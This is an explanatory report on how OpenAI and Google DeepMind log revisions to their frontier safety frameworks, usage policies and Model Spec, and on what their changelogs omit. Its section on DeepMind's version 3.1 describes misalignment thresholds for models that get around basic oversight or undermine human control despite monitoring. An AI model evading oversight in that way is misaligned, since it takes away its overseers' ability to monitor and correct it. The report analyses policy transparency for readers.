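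The blog post explains more clearly than the changelog that Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The changelog item begins with "Clarify" and refers to "maintaining responsible safeguards" in that situation, which barely indicates that they might become weaker. In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" and listed the conditions: it must confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

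OpenAI's record of changes improved in April 2025. The revised framework has a version number, a date and reasons for several of the changes, and its changelog includes some unwelcome ones, such as the end of regular drills. The main weakness is that version 2 doesn't link to the beta, which readers need to find what the changelog omits. OpenAI published version 2 as a separate file, so the revision did not overwrite the beta. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, also holds a copy of the beta (OpenAI, 2023).

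### Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) ends with a list of the two earlier versions, which gives their dates and links to the texts but doesn't describe any changes. Version 3.1 (2026) has a changelog with six items, but it still gives only dates and links for the older versions, including 3.0.

The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards. The six logged changes are:

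1. new Tracked Capability Levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cover harm that is significant but not severe;
2. a single risk area that combines misalignment with AI research, including a process for handling a model that reaches its tracked level;
3. stronger recommended security for models that cross the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation;
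4. more detail on the risk management process;
5. a description of internal governance;
6. a glossary.

Even these entries need checking against the text. The first refers to tracked "levels" for weapons, but the framework defines only one level, as Rijo noticed.

Google DeepMind announced the revision by adding two sentences to its post about version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), rather than writing a new post. The added sentences cover the new tracked levels and the extra detail on risk management, but omit the other four logged changes. The most surprising omission is the stronger security standard, because it reflects well on the company. The standard calls for measures such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework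 v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, treats the standard as one of the revision's two main changes, and Rijo's article mentions it in the headline.

A comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 turns up further changes that the company did not log clearly. Three of them affect when it has to assess a model:

- Under version 3.0, a later version of a model needed a further assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 adds a second condition: the company must also believe that the improvement could undermine its case for regarding the model's risks as acceptable.
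- A new footnote lets the company skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Its internal reviewers must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.
- For models that cross the thresholds for AI research, version 3.0 required a safety review before "large scale" use inside the company. Version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

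The first two changes give the company more room to avoid an assessment, although both have the sensible purpose of saving full assessments for cases that could matter. The third could lead to more or fewer assessments, since it includes small but dangerous uses and excludes large, routine ones. The closest entry in the changelog is "Included more detail on our risk management process". A careful reader might find the right section from that entry, but couldn't tell from it that the conditions have changed.

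Google DeepMind also promised in version 3.0 that the framework "will be updated at least once a year". Version 3.1 changed "updated" to "reviewed", and no changelog item mentions this. The company can now keep its promise without publishing anything, which makes the promise harder for outsiders to check. The older promise may have been unwise, though, because it required a change even if none was needed.

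Version 3.0 had two illustrative misalignment thresholds for models that might undermine human control. The lower one described a model that could get around basic oversight, and version 3.1 keeps its definition almost word for word as a tracked level. Version 3.1 drops the higher one, which described a model that might undermine human control even while the company was monitoring its outputs. The company had listed only "future work" as its response to that threshold, so the change removed no working safeguard, but the framework no longer identifies a point at which monitoring stops being enough.

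The lower threshold now has regular risk assessments, which it didn't have before. It has also moved from the critical levels to the tracked levels, which are for less severe harm. The changelog records the new process and the merging of the two risk areas, but not the deleted threshold.

Google DeepMind's changelog also omits at least one improvement. Under version 3.0, the risk from a model that had crossed a misuse threshold was acceptable "if, for example", certain conditions were met. Version 3.1 drops "for example", which makes the conditions requirements rather than illustrations. Because the omissions don't all favour the company, they look more like loose record-keeping than a plan to hide weaker commitments, but they still misinform readers who rely on the changelog.

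### Why a blog post cannot replace a changelog

Companies write blog posts to explain a revision to a broad audience, so they choose the changes that are most interesting or easiest to present. OpenAI's April 2025 post introduced its list of changes as "targeted improvements", which would not describe the end of yearly drills. Changelogs are selective too, but readers expect them to be more complete than announcements and can fault a company for an omission.

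A changelog inside the policy PDF also stays with it when people save, cite or share the file, whereas a post is at a separate address. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gives the dates of earlier versions but doesn't link to the post that explained what version 3.0 changed. Version 3.1 links to OpenAI's 2025 announcement in a footnote about other companies' policies, but not to Google DeepMind's own announcements.

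The older text is even less likely to lead readers to the announcement, because a company finishes the PDF before it writes the post about the next version and rarely goes back to add a link. The file for version 3.0 has no notice that a newer version exists, though Anthropic's superseded usage policy has one. An index page can help readers who think to look for it. Google DeepMind keeps one with all four versions and their dates.

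Developers can also edit their posts. The one by Flynn and colleagues is now marked "Updated April 17, 2026", but it still opens by announcing that the company is publishing the third iteration "today". It also still describes safety reviews for "large-scale internal deployments", wording that version 3.1 replaced. A visitor could easily take this for the current rule, since the same page announces version 3.1. The update line doesn't show which sentences are new, and only the date on the added section identifies it as later.

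Google DeepMind (2025) explained the changes in version 2.0 in a separate post, and it did the same for version 3.0. Version 3.1 is the only one without a separate release, according to the GovAI team member's review. The framework itself now gives a better account of the changes than before, but people who wait for news of a revision could easily have missed this one.

Even a good post becomes harder to find as a company publishes newer material. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company policies, compared copies of OpenAI's safety page from June and August 2026. In the August copy, newer publications had replaced the April 2025 framework among the featured resources. OpenAI had not withdrawn the framework or, as far as is known, revised it, but visitors to the page were less likely to see it.

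## What do usage-policy changelogs tell readers, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI's usage-policy changelog shows that the rules for customers have changed, and roughly when, but since 2023 it has rarely identified which rules. The company usually describes a whole revision in one sentence. In January 2024 it dropped a ban on military uses without mentioning the removal in the entry. In October 2025, after another one-sentence entry, many people mistook an old rule on medical and legal advice for a new one. The October 2026 entry is the most detailed so far, but it still omits two substantive changes.

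### From tweet generators to "universal" policies

Nine of the 14 entries date from 2021 and 2022, when OpenAI was writing mainly for developers who needed its approval for their applications. Several of these entries specify what changed. The oldest, from 26 February 2021, is "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", which would have been clear to anyone building such a tool. Developers could act on two entries from late 2022 without opening the policy. In October, OpenAI logged that developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an app, as long as they complied with its policies. About two weeks later, it logged that they no longer had to register their apps at all, because it would look for violations itself using automated and manual methods.

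Other early entries were less useful. "Refactored into 'App Review'", from March 2022, means little to anyone who hasn't read the previous text. An entry from November 2021 mentions changes to the lists of approved and disallowed uses but doesn't identify the uses.

The later entries in OpenAI's changelog are just as vague, though the policy now applies to far more people. OpenAI revised the text in January 2024 to be "clearer" and more specific to each service, in January 2025 to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", and in October 2025 to reflect "a universal set of policies" across its products. These phrases describe the aim or layout of a revision, but a customer can't tell from any of them whether a use that was allowed is now forbidden, or the reverse.

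Changelog omissions add up over several revisions. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's February 2023 policy bans "Adult content, adult industries, and dating apps" and high-risk government decision-making. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are automated, and consumer products in medicine, finance, law and news to carry a disclaimer about AI. The October 2025 policy has no general ban on adult content and neither disclosure rule. It bans automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as migration and law enforcement only when no human reviews them. OpenAI may have moved some of the missing duties to other documents, but none of the three changelog entries from that period mentions any of these subjects.

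OpenAI does at least keep its old changelog entries. All ten entries in the February 2023 copy are still in the current list, with trivial differences such as "Tweet / Instagram" becoming "Tweet and Instagram". ConductAtlas compared copies of the page from June and July 2026 and found no material change; the only edits replaced straight apostrophes with curly ones.

### The ban on "military and warfare" uses

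Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, with examples including weapons development and "military and warfare". The research paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces these lines in an appendix. In the rewritten policy, OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare". It told customers not to use its service to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

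The public learned of this change two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). It had mostly gone unnoticed until then, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

OpenAI's first reply matched its changelog. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", since everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said that militaries, like everyone else, could not use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

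The changelog leaves out a reason Felix gave in a later email, which was that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work that fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

Experts who compared the two texts for The Intercept thought OpenAI had weakened its position. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that the old text plainly banned military uses, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, and much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower focus on weapons allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as its tools weren't directly involved in developing weapons.

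The practical effect is harder to judge. A year earlier, OpenAI had been unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban, so the ban may have been weaker than it looked, and the company kept a rule against weapons. But the change almost certainly loosened the policy, because Felix's second email shows that OpenAI wanted to discuss work that the old wording appeared to exclude.

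The change is material by Zhu's criteria because it alters the scope of a prohibition. OpenAI's entry records that the page was revised but doesn't identify even the general subject of this change. Readers could check what was removed because other people had kept the old text. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* included screenshots of both versions.

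OpenAI has since written new rules on the subject, and its changelog did not mention them until 2026.

| Policy text | Rule on military and national security uses | What readers learn from the changelog entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | Bans "military and warfare" uses | Not mentioned in the February 2023 entry |
| 10 January 2024 | Bans harming others, with weapons as an example | Nothing |
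| 29 October 2025 | Bans weapons development, procurement and use; requires OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence purposes | Nothing |
| 20 November 2026 | Also requires approval for law enforcement purposes; allows exceptions for specific partners | Approval is required; exceptions not mentioned |

The approval rule in the October 2025 text partly answers the question Felix had declined to answer, because it shows that OpenAI accepts some national security work and wants to vet it first. OpenAI may have added the rule in October 2025 or in the January 2025 revision, but the rule appears in neither changelog entry.

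### The advice rule that people took for a new ban

The October 2025 revision caused the opposite problem. In it, OpenAI prohibits the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Days after the policy took effect, people claimed on social media that ChatGPT could no longer give such advice. Some news sites repeated the claim. IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* that the chatbot would now only explain general principles and refer people to a professional.

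Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, denied this in a post on 3 November, writing that "this is not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour was unchanged. Tom's Guide quoted the post in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*.

The older texts support Singhal on the main point. In February 2023 OpenAI already banned tailored legal or financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed. It also banned telling people whether they had a particular health condition or how to treat one, with no exception for professional review, so the old wording was stricter on medicine than the new wording. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* cites archived screenshots from March 2025 that also show a restriction on professional advice.

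The rumour also confused OpenAI's rules for customers with its Model Spec, which covers how ChatGPT should answer medical and legal questions. The policy's wording made this mistake easy because "provision of tailored advice" doesn't specify who provides the advice. The provider could be a company selling a legal chatbot, a person passing ChatGPT's answer on to a friend, or ChatGPT itself.

Some journalists used the changelog to rebut the rumour. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* points out that the log showed no recent change in how OpenAI handles sensitive topics. The conclusion was right, but the changelog is weak evidence for it. The January 2024 entry also showed no change on a sensitive topic, even though OpenAI had removed an important rule. When a company summarises a whole policy in one sentence, readers can't infer anything from what the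 sentence omits, so the old text is much better evidence.

The entry also left open whether the revision extended the rule on advice to more customers. PPC Land described the revision as a consolidation of several policy documents. If a company merges rules for separate services into one list, a rule that used to bind only some customers may come to bind all of them. A reader could guess from the word "universal" that this had happened to at least one rule, but not which. Singhal's denial doesn't address the possibility that it happened to the rule on advice.

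Lawyers were among those who treated the revision as a real change. FindLaw, a legal information site, noted that OpenAI had dropped a line about users having the flexibility to use its services "as you see fit" and now referred to "a reasonable bar for acceptable use". Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note for organisations that deploy AI, refers to an "updated policy on professional advice". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such wording as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users. Shifting liability could be a motive for restating a rule even if it is old.

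The brief entry probably didn't start the rumour, since few people who share a post about ChatGPT will have read the changelog first. But reporters and lawyers could have checked the claim quickly if the entry had included one more sentence, explaining that the policy had restricted professional advice since at least 2023 and what the new wording changed.

### What the October 2026 entry covers

The entry for 21 October 2026 is the longest of the 14. In it, OpenAI names five subjects and gives the date the changes take effect. OpenAI also published a help-centre summary with much the same list. The table compares both accounts with the differences between the 2025 and 2026 texts.

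| Subject | Changelog entry | Help-centre summary | Difference between the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training other models | Restrictions clarified | "Existing" restrictions clarified | New section in the usage policy |
| Children and teens | Protections clarified | The same | Longer list, which now names sextortion |
| High-stakes uses | Requirements clarified | The same | Human review now required for actions as well as decisions |
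| National security and law enforcement | Existing principles incorporated; approval requirements set out | Existing principles and their approval requirements incorporated | Approval rule extended to law enforcement |
| Services that resell or route access to models | Approval requirements set out | The same | New approval rule |
| Licensed advice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Rule now covers people who build or offer AI tools that advise others |
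| Exceptions for partners | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | OpenAI may exempt specific partners from some restrictions |

The entry is easiest to misread on national security. OpenAI's 2025 policy already required its approval for national security and intelligence purposes, though a reader of the entry could reasonably think this requirement was new. The new policy extends the requirement to law enforcement. Under the 2025 policy, a police force needed human review before it automated high-stakes decisions, but it did not need OpenAI's approval for other uses, such as summarising case files. From 20 November 2026, it needs approval for any law enforcement purpose.

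OpenAI also incorporated its principles for national security partnerships, which prohibit using its tools for mass domestic surveillance or for evading legal oversight. The full principles are in a separate document, so readers now have to follow that document's history too.

"Clarified" understates the change to the rule on high-stakes uses. The 2025 text banned the automation of high-stakes "decisions" without human review in areas such as housing, insurance and migration. The new text refers to "actions" and includes transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. If a company's AI agent filled in and submitted applications for housing benefit, the company could have argued under the old wording that the housing office made the decision and the agent only sent a form. That argument no longer works, because the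 new wording covers submissions. The change is material by Zhu's criteria because it widens the scope of a rule. OpenAI announced it only partially, naming the subject but not saying that the rule had become broader.

The section on training other models is new to the usage policy, but the help-centre summary is right that OpenAI had such restrictions before. The 14 November edition of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) prohibits customers from using the models' output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It makes exceptions for some classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models.

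The 2026 section is more explicit about its scope. It covers labels, scores and rankings used in training, and people who supply such material "even if you do not train the resulting model". Under the 2023 terms, a data-labelling firm might have argued that it wasn't developing a model. That argument would be hard to make now, although OpenAI preserves any exceptions in a customer's own agreement.

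Neither account mentions the rewritten rule on licensed advice, which had caused the confusion a year earlier. OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids customers to imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. The new wording settles most of the old ambiguity, since people who ask ChatGPT about their own symptoms are clearly not building a tool for others. It may also exempt someone who uses ChatGPT to draft advice for a client, since they aren't building a tool either. The new rule is an improvement, and OpenAI could easily have taken credit for it in the changelog.

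The changelog also omits a more important change. In a new section on approved uses, OpenAI reserves the right to grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and an exception covers only the use it has approved. It gives national security as an example but doesn't limit exceptions to that field, list the restrictions it is willing to waive, or commit to publishing the exceptions it grants. A stated power to make exceptions may be better for customers than private deals that the policy doesn't mention, but the public can no longer assume that a prohibition in the policy applies to everyone.

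Readers also had to look elsewhere for details of the rule on intermediaries. OpenAI requires approval for any service that lets third parties directly access its models, but the policy gives no examples. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that the company had named model routers and AI gateways as examples. These services pass a customer's requests to one or more models. The article also reported that approved providers must examine suspected misuse and apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards. A company that runs a gateway needs these details to know whether the rule applies to it and what approval will involve.

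### Notice, dates and the previous version

OpenAI was better at giving notice of changes than at describing them. It published the October 2026 revision 30 days before the effective date, so customers had time to change a product or apply for approval. It also gave notice of the previous revision, as a copy of its page from 3 October 2025 already contains the text that took effect on 29 October. For the January 2024 revision, however, the changelog has only one date, and the press found the change after it had happened.

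Dates in OpenAI's changelog also don't always mean the same thing. The newest entry in the 3 October 2025 copy is dated 29 October, almost four weeks later, so OpenAI dated that entry by when the policy took effect. In 2026 it used the publication date and put the effective date in the entry's last sentence, which is clearer because readers get both dates. For most of the older entries, readers can't tell which kind of date they have.

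A policy's text can change without a new effective date or changelog entry. In the 3 October 2025 copy of its usage policies, OpenAI wrote that it holds people accountable "for appropriate use of our services". In a copy from 7 November, "appropriate" had become "inappropriate", but the effective date and changelog were the same. OpenAI was obviously correcting a slip, and nobody would have read the first version literally.

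OpenAI's link to the previous version of its policy now stays up longer. In early October 2025 a banner at the top of the policy page pointed to the old text, but by 7 November, nine days after the new policy took effect, the banner and link were gone. People were arguing that week about whether the rule on advice was new, so a link to the old text would have been most useful then. In 2026 OpenAI put the link beside the effective date, and its help-centre summary still pointed to the old text after 20 November. The policy page links directly only to the version immediately before, so a reader who wants to check the January 2024 change needs to find an older copy elsewhere.

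OpenAI already offered its form for update notices in 2025. The help-centre summary is a less dependable record because it shows a relative date and OpenAI replaced its earlier wording, although the new wording kept the same four points.

Less is known about Anthropic's usage-policy record beyond its archived 2024 policy and its email notices. Baker Donelson compares OpenAI's rule on professional advice with revisions that Anthropic announced in August 2025, which also call for human oversight in fields such as law, health care and insurance. It is unclear how Anthropic recorded the changes in its latest version, effective 12 November 2026, or whether Google logs changes to its generative AI policy.

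### OpenAI's archived business terms

OpenAI has kept a better archive for at least some of its contracts. The August 2023 and November 2023 editions of its *Business terms* each have their own web address, a date and a notice that the page is an archived copy, so customers can compare them. For example, the opening of the November edition adds ChatGPT Team to the services covered and names OpenAI Ireland as the contracting company for customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

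Old usage policies matter to customers because they can be part of a contract. The November 2023 edition of OpenAI's business terms incorporates the usage policies, allows OpenAI to suspend a customer for repeated or material violations, and requires the customer to cover certain costs if a third party brings a claim over a violation. The archived terms refer to the usage policies by name but don't reproduce their rules. In a dispute about something a customer did in December 2023, both sides would therefore need the usage policy as it stood that month, including the ban on "military and warfare" uses that OpenAI removed in January 2024.

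Customers may also have trouble finding the archive. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, its index of legal documents, lists the current services agreement and usage policies but no archived editions, so people who start there see no sign that the older contracts are still online.

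## What does keeping a model specification on GitHub add?

OpenAI keeps the text of its Model Spec on GitHub, a website where programmers store files together with their history. Readers can see exactly what changed between any two releases stored there, and can download the whole history so that their copy does not depend on OpenAI. But the public history seems to contain only finished releases, without the drafts between them, and readers have to trust OpenAI for the dates. They also cannot learn from it which release OpenAI used to train a particular model.

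### How Git stores a text

GitHub is built on Git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files. The files and their history form a repository. Each time an author saves a set of changes, Git creates a commit, which contains a snapshot of the files, the author's name, a date, a short message and the identifier of the commit before it.

Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents with a hash function, which turns any amount of text into a short string, usually 40 characters long. The same contents always produce the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Each commit also includes the previous commit's identifier, so in practice nobody can alter an old release of a policy without changing all the later identifiers. Suppose a repository has three commits, A, B and C, one for each release. If the owner changes a word in A, all three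 identifiers change.

A commit identifier is more precise than a version label because it refers to one exact text. Two different files, for example, share Anthropic's label "version 2.1".

A clone is a copy of a repository with its full history. Anyone can clone a public repository with a single command, and the repository's owner cannot change the copy afterwards.

Git offers much weaker evidence of when a change was made. It takes a commit's date from the author's computer or uses whatever date the author enters, so an owner could write a commit today and date it last year. A commit date is a statement by the owner, like a date in any other changelog. The author's name is also just text, unless the author adds a cryptographic signature.

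Owners can also rewrite a repository's history by replacing old commits on their own computer and uploading the result over the version on GitHub, which programmers call a force push. Newcomers then see a complete and consistent history. Only people who have an earlier clone or noted the old commit identifiers can tell that something has changed, and only those with a clone can show what the earlier text was. If Meta had kept its Frontier AI Framework in a public repository, its altered text for version 1.1 would have appeared either as a new commit or as a mismatch with earlier clones. A secret rewrite is riskier in a well-known repository, which probably has many clones, than in an obscure one, which may have none.

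### What OpenAI's repository contains

OpenAI opened the repository on 12 February 2025, the day of the Model Spec's second release. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes the repository's contents as the source text and the prompts OpenAI had used to test its models against the rules. The repository also has a changelog, and OpenAI planned to publish new versions there regularly.

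The archive starts with that second release, so it doesn't include the first draft, which OpenAI published in May 2024. The post that announced the draft, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), is still online with a notice about the February 2025 update, and the changelog of the Preparedness Framework links to the May 2024 rules on persuasion. The repository has no diff between the two releases, although *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, called the revisions major. Readers who want to know what changed have to find the first draft and compare the texts themselves, or rely on someone else's comparison.

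OpenAI dedicated the second release to the public domain under the CC0 licence, and the version of 27 October 2025 repeats the dedication (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI said this was meant to let developers and researchers adapt the document. The dedication also helps preserve the record, because anyone may republish an old version in full without OpenAI's permission.

In October 2025, OpenAI's public repository almost certainly recorded only releases, not the drafting between them. A copy from that month had three commits, about as many as the releases OpenAI had made since opening the repository. The drafting must have involved many more changes, because OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that dozens of people had directly contributed text, that anyone at the company could propose changes, and that staff from many departments approved the final updates. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published any of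 the smaller changes since October 2025.

The repository has one commit per release, so readers can see that a sentence changed between September and October, but not who proposed the change or whether OpenAI considered a stricter wording first. Many open software projects publish this kind of discussion. OpenAI may have good reasons not to, since staff might argue less frankly about sensitive rules if every draft were public. OpenAI also publishes each version at its own dated web address, and the repository isn't very different from that set of copies. Git adds identifiers, ready-made comparisons and a simple way to copy everything at once.

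### The releases

When OpenAI opened the repository, it said it would stop writing a blog post for every update and told readers to follow the Model Spec's website instead. Since then it has described updates in its *Model Release Notes*, a help-centre page mostly about new and retired models. Releasebot, a service that copies such announcements, lists them up to 24 November 2026 in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, but has no Model Spec entry after 29 October.

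| Release | Main changes | How OpenAI announced it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft | Blog post |
| 12 February 2025 | Major revision, with more emphasis on intellectual freedom and customisation | Blog post |
| 12 September 2025 | Renamed the top level of authority "root" and placed it above "system"; added principles for agents, which are models that take actions | Release note, with highlights from the changelog |
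| 27 October 2025 | Extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania; added a section on users' real-world relationships | Release note and a linked blog post |
| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users under 18 | Release note and a linked blog post |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises; removed guidance for older kinds of model | Release note and a linked post about teenagers |
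| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised the text around five values; retired most style guidance | Release note and blog post |

The list may not be complete. Some researchers cite a version dated 11 April 2025, and it is unclear how OpenAI announced that one.

OpenAI has communicated more than it said it would in February 2025, since every later release in the table has at least a release note. But the notes are easy to miss. The August 2026 note comes between an entry about a new model and one about an old model's retirement.

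The date on a note may not be the day it appeared. Releasebot first detected the Model Spec note dated 29 October 2026 on 6 November, although it had detected another OpenAI note with that date on 29 October. OpenAI may have added the Model Spec note late and given it the date of the release, or Releasebot may have missed it for a week.

### How to compare two releases

A reader doesn't need to be a programmer to compare two releases in a GitHub repository.

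1. Open the changelog and choose two releases. If they are not neighbours, the comparison will mix the changes from every release in between.
2. Open the list of commits and find the one for the newer release.
3. Click on it. GitHub displays the changes since the previous commit, with deleted lines in red and added lines in green. For two releases that are further apart, GitHub has a comparison page that accepts any two identifiers.
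4. Look for the changed words within each line. Git compares files line by line, and a line in this kind of file is often a whole paragraph, so one new word can mark the entire paragraph as changed. People who have cloned the repository can ask Git for a word-by-word comparison.
5. Check the level of authority given for each section. It is only one word, but it determines who can override the rule.
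6. Search the new text for anything that seems to have disappeared, because the developer may only have moved it.
7. Read the changelog again and see which of the differences it mentions.

A reader can also paste two of the dated copies from the website into any program that compares documents, without using Git.

### The October 2026 release note and its diff

The release of 29 October 2026 shows how much descriptions of a single revision can differ. OpenAI's blog post announcing it, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The press followed the same outline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also noted that OpenAI had removed most style rules and now called the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Newsroom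 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions that OpenAI adjusted "some behavioral defaults".

Another change concerns side effects, the unintended results of an agent's actions during a task. In September 2025, OpenAI had introduced a rule that models should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer steps that can be undone and cause as little disruption as possible. In the release note for October 2026, OpenAI wrote only that it "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects".

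*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this line from the Model Spec's changelog: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." Working from a diff, Mowshowitz adds that the principle used to be at root level.

The Model Spec ranks its rules, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user or guideline, so a rule moved from root to user drops three levels. Under the October 2025 text, nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but users and developers can explicitly override a user-level rule. For example, an agent asked to clear out old files should by default prefer a method that allows the files to be recovered. If that rule is at user level, the person can tell the agent to ignore it and delete everything permanently without a report.

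Someone who read only the release note would know that the guidance on side effects had changed, but not in which direction. This makes the note a partial announcement by Zhu's criteria. The changelog line gives only the new level, so only readers who remember that the rule was at root can tell how it changed, whereas the diff shows both levels.

The change may have little practical effect. Mowshowitz reports an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. This is plausible because OpenAI's principles already let agents act on a user's explicit or implicit agreement. The new text also includes a root-level rule that GPT should treat side effects as real, even in an apparent simulation or test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The change still matters on paper because it weakens the obligation.

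The phrase "style guidance" is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz found that the new text puts less emphasis on loving humanity and being curious, which each used to have a user-level section, and objected that these are not matters of style. The diff also shows changes to the introduction that the release note omits. The October 2025 text listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new list combines the model's own failures into one category and separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers.

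A diff can also reassure readers. Mowshowitz could report that the red-line principles were unchanged. In these principles, OpenAI promises never to let people use its models for purposes such as creating biological weapons or mass surveillance. Mowshowitz concluded that the new Model Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, which readers of the headlines about a rewritten rulebook might not have expected.

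Even so, a reorganised text is as hard to compare in Git as in a redline. OpenAI had moved and reworded many passages piecemeal, and Mowshowitz used a specially prepared document to follow the changes.

### Why OpenAI's rules and its models differ

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI compared the Model Spec to a written constitution supported by case law, and argued that published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree. The company also argued that publishing the rules forces changes to be explicit. The repository strengthens that argument because it gives outsiders the old wording as well as the new. But an explicit change can still lack an explanation. For example, the line about side effects, as Mowshowitz quotes it, gives no reason.

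The reasons for each change matter because OpenAI changes the rules for very different purposes. Some updates follow new products or public feedback, while others remove advice that models no longer need. For example, OpenAI once told models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, and it explained in March 2026 that newer models learn to do this during training. It probably had a similar reason for removing its guidance for "pre-reasoning models" in August.

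OpenAI says that training sometimes teaches a model to behave in a way that conflicts with the Model Spec. It treats this as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the Model Spec can be reasonable if the model's behaviour turns out to be better than the rule. But OpenAI could also remove a rule just because a model failed to follow it, and the diff would look the same in both cases.

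OpenAI writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead, so a model's training may lag behind the latest update. Models can also fail in unusual situations that training didn't cover, or learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then act differently elsewhere. A reader who sees ChatGPT break a rule can't tell from the Model Spec alone whether the rule is too new to have been included in training or the training didn't work.

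The published Model Spec isn't the full set of instructions OpenAI gives its models. OpenAI says in the October 2025 version that the text may not include every detail, but describes it as fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. OpenAI can also instruct a model through system messages, which users often can't see. It has promised to be open about significant adaptations made this way in its consumer products. The repository's history doesn't record those messages, so a model's behaviour may change without any change to the Model Spec.

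### Scoring old models against new rules

Versions also matter when OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test with 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each answer from 1 to 7 using the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance. An answer counts as compliant if the median of five such scores is 6 or 7.

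| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe caution that some of the increase was to be expected, because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. An older model can lose points for breaking a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, the same month as the first draft of the Model Spec. By the time of the test, the company had added rules about agents, emotional reliance and teenagers.

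As a hypothetical example of this effect, if 30 of the 596 prompts tested newer rules and an old model failed 20 of them, its score would fall by about 3.4 percentage points. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is 17 points, so new rules would have to account for roughly 100 failures to explain all of it. This fits OpenAI's view that the effect is small and most of the improvement is real. OpenAI made a similar judgement in February 2025, when it compared its models with its best system from the previous May. It did not publish a breakdown that would let outsiders check either judgement.

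A better test would score each model twice, once against the current rules and once against those in force when OpenAI trained it. The archive makes this feasible for models trained since February 2025. For GPT-4o, a tester would have to find the May 2024 text elsewhere. The prompts need versions too, because Guo and Wolfe expect to revise them along with the Model Spec. Otherwise a model's score could change between tests even if its behaviour stayed the same.

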